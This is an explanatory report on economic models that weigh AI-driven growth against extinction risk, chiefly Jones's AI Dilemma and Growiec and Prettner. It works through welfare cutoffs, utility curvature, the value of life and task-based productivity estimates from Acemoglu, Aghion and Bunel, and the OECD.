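# The size and timing of AI-driven growth in models of acceptable catastrophe risk

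## What the growth assumption does in models that weigh AI against extinction

Economists who study long-run growth have begun to ask how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for the prosperity that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might bring. Their models compare a future without the technology, in which living standards rise at their usual pace, with one in which people use it and consumption grows faster, but there is some chance that everyone dies. The comparison gives an acceptable-risk cutoff, which is the largest one-time extinction probability at which using AI gives at least as much expected welfare as not using it.

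Any such cutoff depends on an assumption about how much growth AI brings, and economists disagree widely about that. Published figures range from a productivity gain of under one percent over a decade to growth of 20–30% a year.

### Two worlds and a planner

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, set out the comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Each world has a growth rate, the percentage by which consumption per person rises each year. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. At 10% a year, it would double every seven years.

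Other estimates are of AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP growth is the part of economic growth that does not come from adding workers and machines. A rise in TFP raises output, and people are better off to the extent that they consume the extra output.

A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts the welfare of everyone alive now or later, chooses between the two worlds. Call total welfare without AI W₀ and total welfare with AI, provided humanity survives, W₁. Extinction counts as zero. If using AI carries a one-time extinction probability p, its expected welfare is (1 − p) × W₁, and the planner uses AI as long as this is at least W₀. Setting the two sides equal gives the cutoff:

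p* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The cutoff therefore depends on the percentage by which AI improves the whole future. The planner accepts a risk of up to 50% if AI makes the future twice as good, but only a little under 5% if AI makes it 5% better. A growth assumption affects the cutoff only by changing W₁, and a large change in growth can have a small effect on W₁.

### From consumption to welfare

To get from consumption to welfare the planner needs a utility function, which assigns a number to how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. An extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the function flattens as consumption rises. Its curvature, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. (Some papers write θ for the same quantity.) Jones uses a standard form, in which c is consumption and ū is a constant:

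u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

If today's consumption is 1, then with γ = 1, or log utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility, and utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. The first doubling then adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and all further growth adds at most another 0.25. Utility cannot exceed ū, so fast growth mainly brings people close to that limit sooner.

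The model includes the constant ū because extinction is a possible outcome. In most economic problems everyone stays alive, so adding a constant to utility changes no decision. Here death must also have a utility, which Jones sets at zero. That choice is arbitrary, since utility has no natural starting point, but it makes the constant necessary. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so the planner would prefer extinction to survival however rich people became. A positive constant fixes this, and its size determines how much people lose when they die.

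The size of ū can be estimated from what people pay for safety. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that, at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. Someone aged 40 might live 40 more years, so $10 million per life comes to about $250,000 per year of life. Jones divides this by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person and finds that v, the value of a year of life, is about 6 years of consumption. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v equals ū − 1, so ū is 7. With γ = 1, ū is 6.

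The US Department of Transportation has raised its dollar value of a life from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Dividing as before gives $355,000 for a year of life, and v stays at 6 if consumption per person has reached about $59,000.

A weakness of the method is that it treats extinction as a collection of individual deaths. A 10% chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones notes that many people judge the two differently and that giving extinction extra weight could lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer a reason for the difference, which is that births can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone.

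### Discounting and hazard rates

The planner adds up utility over all future years but gives later years less weight. The effective discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. Deaths raise the rate, since fewer of today's people will be alive to enjoy later consumption, and births lower it. Jones uses 1% for impatience net of births and 1% for mortality, for a total of 2%. At that rate, a constant benefit that lasts forever is worth 50 times its yearly amount.

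Other discount rates are defensible. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper for non-economists, gives roughly 2–4% as the range used by the US and UK governments, and less than 1% as the likely choice of people who put great weight on the far future. A steady background risk of extinction also acts like discounting. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), society's discount rate is the individual death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate.

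Models can treat extinction risk as a single gamble at the start, as the cutoff formula does, or as a hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. A hazard rate of 1% a year leaves a 67% chance of surviving 40 years. Jones uses a hazard rate in a simpler model, where the planner decides how long to run the AI. Each further year brings growth at rate g and a probability δ of losing everything, so the planner keeps it running until the value of a year of life reaches g/δ.

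With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the ratio of growth to hazard is 10, and the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life reaches that ratio. This value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. With γ = 1, consumption has to multiply by 55 before the value reaches 10, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ = 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of 4%. If the hazard is 2% a year, the planner never turns the AI on, because the ratio is 5 and the value of a year of life already exceeds it.

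This simpler model assumes no growth outside the AI years. When Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year with the AI switched off, the best running time in one of his cases falls from 37 years to 15. Only growth beyond what people would have had anyway counts as a benefit of AI, so the two-world comparison gives the world without AI its own growth path.

### The standard case, worked once

The standard case takes its numbers from Jones: baseline growth of 2% a year, an effective discount rate of 2%, and v = 6. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year, that γ = 2, and that the whole extinction risk falls at the moment people adopt the technology. Utility at time t is 7 − 1/c, and consumption grows at rate g from a starting value of 1. Discounting at rate r and adding up over all future time gives

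W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The term 7/r is the value the future would have if everyone's utility were at its upper limit from today on. It equals 350 when r is 2%. The other term is the shortfall from that limit, which shrinks as people get richer.

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

Cutoff: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Welfare is measured in years of present-day consumption. Growth at 10% removes two thirds of the shortfall, a gain of 16.7 years, while extinction destroys 325. The planner accepts a 4% risk of extinction, which gives the AI world an expected welfare of 328, but refuses a 5% risk, which lowers it to 324.6.

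With log utility, the same inputs give 350 without AI and 550 with it, for a cutoff of 36%. Jones gets 35% with γ at 1.01. The growth assumption is the same as in the earlier calculation, so the sevenfold difference in acceptable risk comes entirely from the curvature of the utility function.

The value of a year of life, v, has a similarly large effect on the result. With γ = 2, raising v from 6 to 12 lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.6%, because more is lost in extinction while the gain from growth stays the same. This helps explain why Growiec and Prettner, who also compare W₀ with (1 − p) × W₁, get far smaller cutoffs. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and set utility to zero there, so that life has positive value only above subsistence, rather than choosing the constant in the utility function to match what people pay for safety. Reproducing the cutoffs in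 their tables requires today's consumption to be about 47,000 times subsistence. With γ = 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones, and their cutoffs come out at about a thousandth of one percent or lower. Growth explains almost none of the difference between that figure and 4.9%.

AI might also lower mortality, a benefit that a growth rate does not capture. If it halved mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives offset extinction risk directly, and the ceiling on utility does not limit their value. The standard case leaves mortality unchanged to isolate the effect of growth.

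### The growth numbers in use

Jones chose 10% growth to give the benefit of the doubt to the possibility that AI is incredibly useful, not as a forecast. He calls the rate extraordinarily rapid and notes that, in a standard model where growth comes from research, it would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an account of the work from Jones's institute at Stanford, describes 10% as one of the most optimistic forecasts and reports his warning that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. The high rate strengthens any finding against taking the risk, because a planner with γ = 2 who turns down a 5% risk at 10% growth would also turn it down at slower growth.

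Jones's later view of growth is more restrained. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) compares production to a chain whose weak links are the tasks that people must still do. These tasks limit output even if machines are superb at others, and growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Based on the journal version of that essay, the economics blog Conversable Economist expects AI's effects on growth to be modest for at least a decade or two (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

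*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) is the usual reference for a low estimate. Acemoglu starts from the share of work tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each, and finds that total factor productivity rises by no more than 0.66% over ten years. At the high end, Growiec and Prettner assume that machines do all the work, so output can grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, at 20–30% a year. They test growth rates from 5% to 40% and use 1.75% for the world without AI.

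The table puts these assumptions on one scale, with growth compounding continuously, as in the models. For Acemoglu, it adds the full 0.66% to consumption on top of 2% baseline growth.

| Assumption | Consumption per person after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| No advanced AI, 2% a year | 1.22 |
| Acemoglu, one-time gain of 0.66% | 1.23 |
| Jones, 10% a year | 2.7 |
| Growiec and Prettner, 20% a year | 7.4 |
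| Growiec and Prettner, 30% a year | 20 |

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the spread in the estimates to a disagreement about the technology itself. The high estimates assume artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and assume that it improves itself. The low estimates consider only models of roughly the GPT-4 generation (2023) and assume that slow adoption will limit the gains. On that reading, Acemoglu's figure and the 20–30% figure could each be correct for the technology it assumes.

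The numbers also differ in kind. Acemoglu's is a level gain, meaning that output rises once and growth then returns to its old rate. Jones's is a growth-rate gain, a lasting rise in the yearly rate, so its effect compounds. His calculation assumes that consumption grows at 10% a year from the day people adopt AI, with no years of building and reorganising first, and that it does so forever. After a century at that rate, consumption per person would be about 22,000 times today's.

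Jones applies the 10% growth rate directly to consumption, the only input to the utility function. But an economy could reach 10% output growth by investing a growing share of its output in computers and factories, in which case household consumption would grow more slowly than output.

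## How the maximum acceptable risk changes with the assumed growth rate

In the standard case, AI that raises growth to 10% a year justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9% if γ = 2 and up to 36% if γ = 1. Changing only the growth rate shows how much each cutoff depends on it.

The table below applies Jones's formula to the standard case. Jones reports the cutoffs for 10% growth and infinite growth with γ = 2 and γ = 3, and the 100% cutoff for infinite growth with log utility. The other entries are new calculations from the same formula.

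| Yearly growth with AI | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.066% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| 3% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 56% | 13.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 67% | 14.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite | 100% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The rate in the top row is Acemoglu's 0.66% spread evenly over ten years, or 0.066 percentage points a year. The calculation treats this one-time gain as continuing forever, which overstates the benefit of AI.

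With γ = 2, the maximum acceptable risk varies greatly among low growth estimates. O'Neill and colleagues take 1.25% over ten years, or 0.12% a year, as the midpoint of Acemoglu's estimates for GDP. They also use a more optimistic estimate of 7% over ten years, or 0.68% a year. If these gains lasted forever, the maximum acceptable risks would be 0.2% and 1.1%. The more optimistic estimate justifies about nine times as much risk as the 0.066-point gain. The maximum acceptable risk varies much less among the highest growth rates. One of their scenarios reaches growth of 18% a year in 2045, and another has 30%. If these rates started today and lasted forever, the maximum acceptable risks would be 5.8% and 6.3%.

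### Why faster growth stops raising the cutoff

When γ = 2, people's utility is now 6 and can never exceed 7, so growth can raise it by at most a sixth.

Faster growth shortens the time it takes to get close to the ceiling. A tenfold rise in consumption, which closes 90% of the gap, takes 115 years at 2% growth, 23 years at 10% and just under eight years at 30%. Raising growth from 2% to 10% brings the tenfold rise forward by 92 years, but raising it from 10% to 30% brings it forward by only another 15.

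Without AI, the shortfall from the ceiling is worth 25 years of consumption. AI that raises growth to g removes this share of it:

(g − baseline growth) / (g + discount rate)

With both rates at 2%, the share is a fifth when g is 3%, half at 6%, two thirds at 10% and seven eighths at 30%. Raising growth from 2% to 3% is worth five years of consumption, while raising it from 29% to 30% is worth about five weeks.

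An economic singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, would remove the whole shortfall. Jones derives the cutoff for this case when mortality stays the same. With g₀ for baseline growth and r for the effective discount rate, it is

p* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

For γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. Today's utility is 1/7 below the ceiling, and ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, in discounted terms.

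In the formula, the growth rate of the world without AI can matter more than the growth rate of the world with it. Growiec and Prettner point out that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could slow ordinary growth in the coming decades. With γ = 2, if baseline growth were 1% instead of 2%, the cutoff for AI that brings 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 7.3%. That is slightly more risk than the planner would accept for infinite consumption when baseline growth is 2%.

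Log utility has no upper bound, and each extra percentage point of permanent growth adds 25 years of consumption to welfare, whether growth rises from 2% to 3% or from 29% to 30%. The cutoff still flattens somewhat at higher growth rates because a probability cannot exceed 100%. But it rises from about one in three at 10% growth to about two in three at 30%, so disputes about high growth rates matter here, though they barely matter with γ = 2.

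### Jones's results for 10% and infinite growth

Jones calculates the one-time risk that a planner would accept for three values of γ, using 1.01 to stand in for log utility. The table gives his results for the case where AI leaves mortality unchanged. In the last column, the effective discount rate is 0.55% instead of 2%, which gives future people more weight.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite growth | Infinite growth, lower discount rate |
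|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that reworks his equations, also notes that raising growth from 10% to infinity barely changes the results. Both remarks are fair for γ = 2 and γ = 3, where the maximum acceptable risk rises by about two percentage points or less, but not for γ = 1.01, where it rises from 35% to 93%.

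Jones attributes the contrast to whether utility has an upper limit, but his own table suggests that it depends on how close the limit is. With γ = 1.01, utility has a limit of 106, compared with a utility of 6 today, and getting halfway there would require consumption to double a hundred times. A limit that distant makes practically no difference at any growth rate that economists discuss.

How far away the ceiling is also determines the growth rate at which additional growth stops mattering much. Rearranging Jones's formula shows that AI delivers half the welfare gain of a singularity when growth reaches

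2 × baseline growth + discount rate / (γ − 1)

In the standard case, that growth rate is 5% a year with γ = 3, 6% with γ = 2, 8% with γ = 1.5 and 204% with γ = 1.01. Someone who accepts γ = 2 can therefore ignore most of the disagreement about explosive growth, but someone who assumes γ is close to 1 (log utility) cannot.

With log utility or any less curved utility function, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to favour γ above 1, in line with much of the economics literature. His objection is an intuition about an extreme case. It carries some weight, because a utility function that implies accepting a 99% chance of extinction is hard to trust when it implies accepting a 30% chance. But nobody expects infinite consumption, and the objection does not show which value of γ above 1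 is right.

In the last column of the table, the planner accepts less risk when the future gets more weight, which may seem odd because AI could make that future better. With γ = 2, people in the distant future are close to the ceiling on utility whether or not AI arrives, so giving them more weight increases the loss from extinction but hardly increases the gain from AI. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. With log utility and 10% growth, a more patient planner accepts more risk, because the advantage of the AI world keeps widening. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.55% then raises the maximum acceptable risk from 36% to 60%.

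The ceiling applies to consumption per person but not to the number of people, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare values a larger population without diminishing returns. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* assumes that AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and gets a cutoff of 52%. The cutoff drops to 8% with a curved utility function for population as well. So a high cutoff is still possible with γ = 2, but it then depends on how valuable it is to create additional people.

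### Growiec and Prettner's results for immediate extinction

Growiec and Prettner vary growth more systematically in a manuscript of April 2026. Growiec's publication list places the final version in *Economic Modelling*. In the scenario closest to the standard case, AI either kills everyone at once or brings fast growth forever. These are the manuscript's cutoffs for that scenario at a discount rate of 3%, with θ in place of γ.

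| Yearly growth with AI | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | Any risk below 100% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | Any risk below 100% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | Any risk below 100% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | Any risk below 100% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Growth has its largest effect in the θ = 0.7 column. Utility there rises so steeply with consumption that total welfare becomes infinite at 10% growth with a 3% discount rate. The planner accepts a risk of up to 40% at 5% growth and any risk short of certainty at 10%. Welfare becomes infinite when the growth rate reaches the discount rate divided by 1 − θ, so with a 5% discount rate this would happen at about 17% growth. This result is better evidence of a problem with the welfare formula than of what people should do, since a small change in the discount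 rate moves the point at which almost any risk becomes acceptable.

For θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner treat as realistic, raising the assumed growth rate from 5% to 40% nearly triples the maximum acceptable risk, but it remains below a third of one percent.

One passage in the manuscript gives the cutoff for θ = 1.5 and 30% growth as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%, which a recalculation confirms. The error seems to come from adding a percent sign to the table's probability of 0.0028 without multiplying by 100.

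The manuscript has a second slip at θ = 1.5 and a 1% discount rate, where it lists a cutoff of 0.17% for both 5% and 10% growth. The cutoff for 5% growth should be about 0.11%. A neighbouring table, which adds only a tiny risk of later extinction, has 0.11% in the same position.

Another claim in the text is that a more patient population would accept a higher risk. The table supports this for log utility, but not for θ = 1.5 and 30% growth, where the cutoff falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. Jones's results show the same pattern, and the ceiling on utility explains it in both cases.

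Faster growth also increases how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With log utility and a 3% discount rate, it is 71% if AI brings 5% growth and 87.5% if it brings 30%. The share rises because a future with faster growth is worth more, so extinction would be a greater loss. A high growth forecast can therefore support both accepting more risk and spending far more to reduce it.

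### Why the two papers differ at the same growth rate

With γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the standard case gives a cutoff of 14.1%, and Growiec and Prettner get 0.28%. Almost all of the gap comes from the value of a year of life, and little of it comes from their slightly different discount rate and baseline growth rate.

Jones sets v at 6 for every γ. In Growiec and Prettner's model, v follows from starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, so it changes with θ. It is about 10.8 with log utility, not far from Jones's 6, but about 430 with θ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with θ = 2. When the utility function is more curved, people today are already closer to the ceiling on utility and would lose more by dying.

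New calculations from the papers' formulas, changing one input at a time, show how much the cutoff depends on v. At θ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, lowering v from 430 to 6 raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. With θ = 2, it rises from 0.0012% to 7.8%. With log utility and 10% growth, the same change in v raises Growiec and Prettner's cutoff from 19.5% to 29.5%. Then lowering the discount rate to 2% raises it to 37.5%, close to the 36% of the standard case.

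Once γ is equal, faster growth raises the cutoff by a similar proportion in both papers, though Growiec and Prettner's cutoff starts far lower than Jones's. With θ = 1.5 and v reset to 6, moving from 5% to 40% growth raises the cutoff from 6.6% to 16.6%, a factor of 2.5. In Growiec and Prettner's table, it rises by a factor of 2.8.

The lower value of life is easier to defend. At consumption of $40,000 a year, v = 430 makes a year of life worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. The implied subsistence level, around 85 cents a year, is also implausible. Growiec and Prettner describe their starting point as today's consumption level. If their 47,000 is yearly consumption in dollars, which would be a reasonable figure, they have in effect set subsistence at one dollar a year. Setting it at $1,000 instead, as an illustration, would lower v to about 12 and raise the cutoff for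 θ = 1.5 and 30% growth from 0.28% to 9%.

This does not make v = 6 correct for extinction. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is worth more than the sum of individual lives could deliberately choose a much higher v. The very low cutoffs for θ above 1 would then depend mainly on that judgement, and the growth rate would still have little effect.

Even at a fixed γ, v is lower for poorer people, so Jones expects them to be more willing to accept risk in exchange for growth. In the standard case with γ = 2 and 10% growth, someone with half the average consumption would accept a risk of up to 10%, and someone with twice the average only 2.4%. The maximum acceptable risk depends more on whose preferences are used than on whether growth is 10% or 30%.

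### When the growth assumption decides the matter

The calculation can also be reversed to find the growth rate that would justify a given extinction risk. The next table shows these growth rates for the standard case, again newly calculated from Jones's formula.

| Extinction risk | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 10.7% | No rate |
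| 10% | 3.6% | 9.5% | No rate | No rate |
| 20% | 5.5% | No rate | No rate | No rate |
| 50% | 16% | No rate | No rate | No rate |

If the risk is 1%, AI must permanently add somewhere between a tenth of a percentage point and about two points to growth to justify it. Disagreement among low growth estimates can therefore change the decision, while growth of 10% or 30% would lead to the same decision because either is more than enough. If the risk is 10% and γ is 2 or more, the growth rate does not matter, because even infinite consumption would not justify the risk.

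Between those cases, a plausible change in the growth rate reverses the decision for some combinations of γ and risk. With γ = 1.5 and a risk of 10%, the planner refuses AI that brings 5% growth but accepts AI that brings 10% growth. With γ = 2 and a risk of 5%, the planner narrowly refuses at 10% growth and accepts at 20%.

Estimates of the risk cover this whole range. Growiec and Prettner report that AI experts and technology leaders have repeatedly given probabilities above 10% for the next 25 to 75 years. They represent the low estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of later extinction. Whether AI raises growth to 2.1% or 4% should matter to someone who shares the low estimate, but a better growth forecast would not be useful to someone with γ = 2 who believes the higher figures.

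The evidence on γ does not settle which column to use. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, and Growiec and Prettner consider 0.7 to 2 a comfortable range for the published estimates. Within that range, some planners would take a one-in-three risk for 10% growth, while others would refuse a one-in-twenty risk.

The estimates of γ also don't directly measure attitudes to extinction. In these models, γ determines both how willing people are to shift consumption between years and how much danger they accept. Growiec and Prettner warn that the same value may not describe both when everyone's survival is at stake. They cite work in evolutionary theory by Robson and Samuelson, which suggests that people should be more averse to risks that hit everyone at once than to equally large individual risks. This would favour a higher γ than studies of individuals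 find, which would reduce the effect of growth on the maximum acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that the decision could fall to a few leaders of AI companies, whose past successes point to an unusually high tolerance for risk and who also face pressure from competitors. In the standard case, a leader with log utility would refuse a 50% chance of human extinction if they expected 10% growth, but accept it if they expected 20%.

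## Small estimates built up from individual work tasks

With γ = 2, a planner who faces a 1% extinction risk would refuse AI that permanently adds 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth, but accept AI that adds 0.7 points. Economists have published both growth figures as ten-year averages, which they calculated by adding up the savings from AI on individual work tasks.

### Hulten's theorem

The adding-up relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When some tasks become cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly the size of the saving times the weight of those tasks in the economy:

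TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. The same bookkeeping then frees up labor and equipment worth 0.2% of GDP. Other industries can use these resources, so total output rises by about 0.2%. In a competitive economy, wages and prices already reflect what the resources are worth elsewhere, so we can estimate the gain without knowing where they go.

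The theorem explains why a large effect in an experiment can produce only a small national gain. For example, a tool that cuts the cost of a task by 40% raises productivity by only 0.4% if the task is 1% of the economy.

### The four numbers behind 0.66%

Acemoglu splits each of the two terms into two factors, which gives him four numbers to multiply. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) trace where each number came from.

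The first is the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI could speed up substantially. He takes 19.9% from a study that rated thousands of job tasks against the abilities of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The second is the share of those tasks for which using AI will be profitable within ten years. He takes 23% from a study that compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages they would save US firms. Multiplied together, the two shares imply that AI affects 4.6% of the economy.

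The third number is the saving in labour costs, 27%. It averages two experiments, one in customer service with a gain of 14% and one in professional writing with a gain of 40%. He left out an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, because the programming task was too narrow. The fourth number is labour's share of the cost of these tasks, since the saving applies to wages but not to equipment. The published result implies a share of about 0.535:

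0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The first draft of the paper, from April 2024, used 0.57 for the labour share, and Acemoglu reported a gain of 0.71%.

He considers even 0.66% too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. A model can learn to write a standard letter because a good one is recognisable. Other work, such as diagnosing an unusual fault, depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for such tasks cuts his estimate by about a fifth, to less than 0.53%. For illustration, the cut would be that large if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on them.

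GDP rises by more than TFP because more productive firms also buy more equipment. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 0.93–1.16% over the ten years if AI leads to a modest rise in investment, and by 1.4–1.56% if it leads to a large investment boom. The lower range equals TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% divided by a labour share of 0.57, the usual way to account for equipment that grows in step with output.

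### Changing one number at a time

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so the most uncertain ones matter most. Aghion and Bunel keep the formula but choose their own values from the research literature. The table puts their values into the 0.66% calculation one at a time, leaving the other three numbers unchanged.

| Number changed | Acemoglu's value | Aghion and Bunel's central value | Resulting TFP gain | Their highest value | Resulting TFP gain |
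|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% | 68% | 2.3% |
| Share profitable within ten years | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.7% |

No single change raises the gain above 2.3%. Using all the central values together gives a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Using all the lowest values gives 0.07 points a year, and using all the highest gives 1.24. In proportional terms, exposure accounts for nearly half of the tenfold difference at the central values, and the profitable share accounts for about a third.

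The change to the profitable share is better supported. The 23% reflects what computer vision cost when the study appeared, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that computing won't get cheaper for a decade. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, and at that pace the share would reach roughly 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Aghion and Bunel add that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI, which covers a much wider field and has improved faster in areas such as understanding speech.

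Aghion and Bunel's 60% figure for exposure is less secure. It comes from a study of the abilities each occupation requires, which can count a whole job as exposed even if AI speeds up only part of it. Applying a 40% saving to 60% of the economy therefore probably counts too much work. With the original 19.9% and their other central values, the gain is 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year.

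### The OECD and Goldman Sachs estimates

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, apply the method industry by industry. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25–0.6 points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4–0.9 points to growth in output per worker. Slides with the same title (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) list the inputs. AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive in every main scenario. At the low end, 23% of firms adopt AI that has only the basic abilities of a language model. At the high end, 40% adopt it and extra software extends its abilities.

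The low scenario uses the same 23% as Acemoglu's calculation and nearly the same saving per task, but its result is almost four times as large. This is partly because the OECD team does not multiply by labour's share of costs. They argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and an office, so the saving covers capital as well as wages. That choice alone nearly doubles the result. Their model also includes sales between industries, so cheaper legal advice lowers costs for every business that buys it.

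The adoption rates are based on how quickly earlier technologies such as electricity and computers spread. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended their work to the G7 countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* and projected that 30–60% of US firms would use AI in their core business by 2034. They count only regular use in core functions, not occasional help with an email. The projected gain in output per worker is 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year in the United States and Britain, but 0.2–0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the office-based industries where AI helps most.

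The newest US estimate is higher again, with AI adding up to a possible 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) bases this estimate on productivity projections for 65 industries. It still assumes a 30% gain per task, so the increase from 0.6 must come from elsewhere in the calculation. Faster adoption, with the rate rising from 40% to 60%, would be enough to produce it.

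The OECD's estimate for income per person is the most useful for the welfare comparison, because income is closer to consumption than TFP is. In *AI meets trade* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues allow for international trade and expect AI to add 0.1–0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person, depending on the country.

Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years is close to Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, but it covers world output rather than US productivity and uses a different method. Goldman's economists estimated that AI could automate some of the work in about two thirds of US occupations, and between a quarter and half of the workload in most of those. They combined the resulting savings with the output of displaced workers who find new jobs and a productivity boost for those who stay. They estimated that AI would add 1.5 percentage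 points a year to growth in US output per worker for a decade, which compounds to about 16%. In their slides, Filippucci and colleagues call Goldman's framework "atheoretical" because no model of the economy determines how these effects combine.

The table lists the estimates for US TFP that share the task method.

| Estimate | Exposure | Adoption within ten years | Saving or gain per task | Labour share applied | TFP gain, points a year |
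|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024), low | By industry, basic abilities | 23% | 30% | None | 0.25 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024), high | By industry, extended abilities | 40% | 30% | None | 0.6 |

### Large savings strain the formula

Hulten's formula is an approximation for small changes because it weights each saving by the task's present share of the economy, which can change as the task gets cheaper. The size of the error depends on how people respond to lower prices. They may need every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become, or they may spend a constant share of their money on each task and so buy more of whatever gets cheaper.

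The next table shows two of the estimates recalculated under both assumptions. The last row is an invented case in which AI cuts costs by 80% in half the economy.

| Case | Hulten's formula | Fixed proportions | Constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.72% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Half the economy, costs down 80% | 40% | 67% | 124% |

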